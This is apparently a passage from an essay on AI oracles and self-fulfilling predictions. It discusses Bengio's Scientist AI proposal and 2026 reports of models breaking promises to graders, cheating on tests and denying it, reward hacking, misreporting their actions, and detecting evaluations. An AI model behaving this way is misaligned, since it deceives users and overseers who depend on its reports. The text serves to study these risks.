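Scoring answers only for truth, and ignoring what readers do with them, is a remedy that works for most questions but fails when an answer can make itself true. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will fail on Friday, the customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, whereas they would have left their money there and the bank would have survived if the oracle had predicted that instead. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the oracle gives.

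### Following an answer does not turn its source into an agent

If people do whatever an oracle recommends, its words control what happens whether or not it has goals. Goals still matter, because an oracle that has them would change its answer if people were going to respond to it differently. A weather forecaster who expects rain will predict it whether listeners will cancel a picnic or sow a field. Someone who wanted the picnic cancelled would predict rain only if that would stop it, and would say something else if the picnickers liked getting wet. Only the second person has agency in the worrying sense, because if people tried to avoid the outcome, that person would give a new answer that brought it about.

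That seems enough to reject the claim that following an oracle makes it an agent. The distinction is less clear when someone connects the answers directly to a machine. If a program only rates chess moves and a robot always plays the top-rated one, the two together are a strong chess player, although the ratings haven't changed. Likewise, an oracle that writes control software for a robot could become part of an agent if someone installs the software without reading it. Its users can choose not to do that, but their choice wouldn't stop the oracle from being an agent if it had an aim of its own.

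### Bengio's proposal for an oracle without agency

The most developed attempt to build such an oracle is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early paper on the design, argues that an AI's agency is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world at the same time. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, leave out the goals, and greatly limit the means.

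In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how this might work. Their design centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given a fixed body of evidence. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. They want the Predictor to describe plans without carrying them out, as a historian of crime can describe a fraud without committing one.

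Two parts of the training are meant to ensure this. Before training, a program turns most texts into reports of what somebody claimed. If a website states that a certain herb cures cancer, the data record that the website made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the herb works. This is supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating the people who wrote the texts and adopting their goals. The training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning nobody rewards or selects a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. That would rule out the usual practice of training a chatbot on whether people liked its replies.

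Any agency that users need goes into a separate program, built around the Predictor, that people can read and audit. Before releasing an answer, this program queries the Predictor for the probability that the release would cause specified harms, and it withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. When several predictions would be self-fulfilling, as in the bank example, the program selects one using rules written by people.

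Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, under certain assumptions:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They correspond roughly to the share of harmful designs in the pump example and the hundredfold pull towards them. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These values are invented, since nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system.

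They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. If a disaster required the Predictor to misjudge 20 separate safety questions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the chance of all 20 going wrong would be one in 10²⁰. That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent, and one false belief could cause all 20. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward causing harm. The inequality has a proof, but both expectations rest on argument. They have also only listed requirements for preparing the data so far, without a finished method, and they acknowledge that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

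Even if Scientist AI works as intended, it deals mainly with selection. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and harms from people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. Their guarantee is relative to what the evidence supports, and they leave open whether the evidence is good enough to recognise the relevant dangers. For example, an ideal Predictor with all the knowledge of 1930 would probably have honestly declared CFCs safe.

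Their proposal would help with one half of the problem. It would move an oracle from the right-hand column of the pump table towards the left, where an ordinary imperfect check is useful again. It could also narrow the verification gap a little, because users could ask for the probability of a particular harm and see the statements behind the estimate. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI and independent verification as complementary, with the Predictor anticipating risks and separate controls checking the system as a whole. The need for separate controls suggests that the absence of agency is not enough.

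### What developers and testers reported in 2026

Companies instead train their leading models partly by rewarding outputs that graders approve of, and Bengio and colleagues think this favours steering people over answering them plainly and honestly. Restricting such a model to answering questions would make it an oracle, but it would keep whatever habits it had learned for choosing what to say.

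The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes how the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents, so that each copy "believed" something different about its situation. In one set of documents, the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set swapped what the leaders and the grader favored. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file during a programming task, though they couldn't finish the task without editing it.

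A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This resembles the test with the weather forecaster, in that the task stayed the same and the model's behaviour changed with the reaction it could expect from the grader, even though the leaders wanted the opposite. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of selection without anybody asking for it, but it tested a version of one older model in an artificial situation, so it doesn't give a rate for current systems.

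A system that pursues a grader's approval is trying to pass the check, which is enough to raise the miss rate even though the system isn't aiming at harm. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in which they could cheat. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked. The denials are more worrying than the cheating for an oracle's users, because someone who can't check an answer will naturally ask the oracle whether it did the work properly, as one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

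On 17 September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI had disclosed similar cases of its own models fabricating information and hiding from testers. OpenAI added that it didn't think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

Eleven days later the company said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it fell short in reporting its work to them. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original *Wall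 Street Journal* report, describes the second problem more bluntly, saying that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about which actions it had or hadn't taken.

Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle is lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Pushing on towards a result and claiming a result that doesn't exist could be related faults, though none of these reports establishes that. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to look for the root cause and then use training that rewards the right behaviour. The same underlying model would still be the basis for later versions of GPT-6.

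OpenAI could catch these false reports because it could compare them with what the model had done. If an oracle claims to have simulated a protein 500 times and found no sign that it is toxic, its developer can check the logs to see whether the simulations took place, but the logs won't show whether the protein is safe. The tests therefore show that deceptive answers occur where people can check them, but don't measure how often they occur where people can't.

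Later results are more encouraging for some companies. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the security company Gray Swan's comparison of how often models exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

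A range from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests that this behaviour depends on developers' choices and isn't simply a result of a model being capable. It doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, because exploiting a scoring flaw and misreporting one's work are different faults. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can now detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that can't detect testing, because the model may behave differently after the test, when people rely on its answers.
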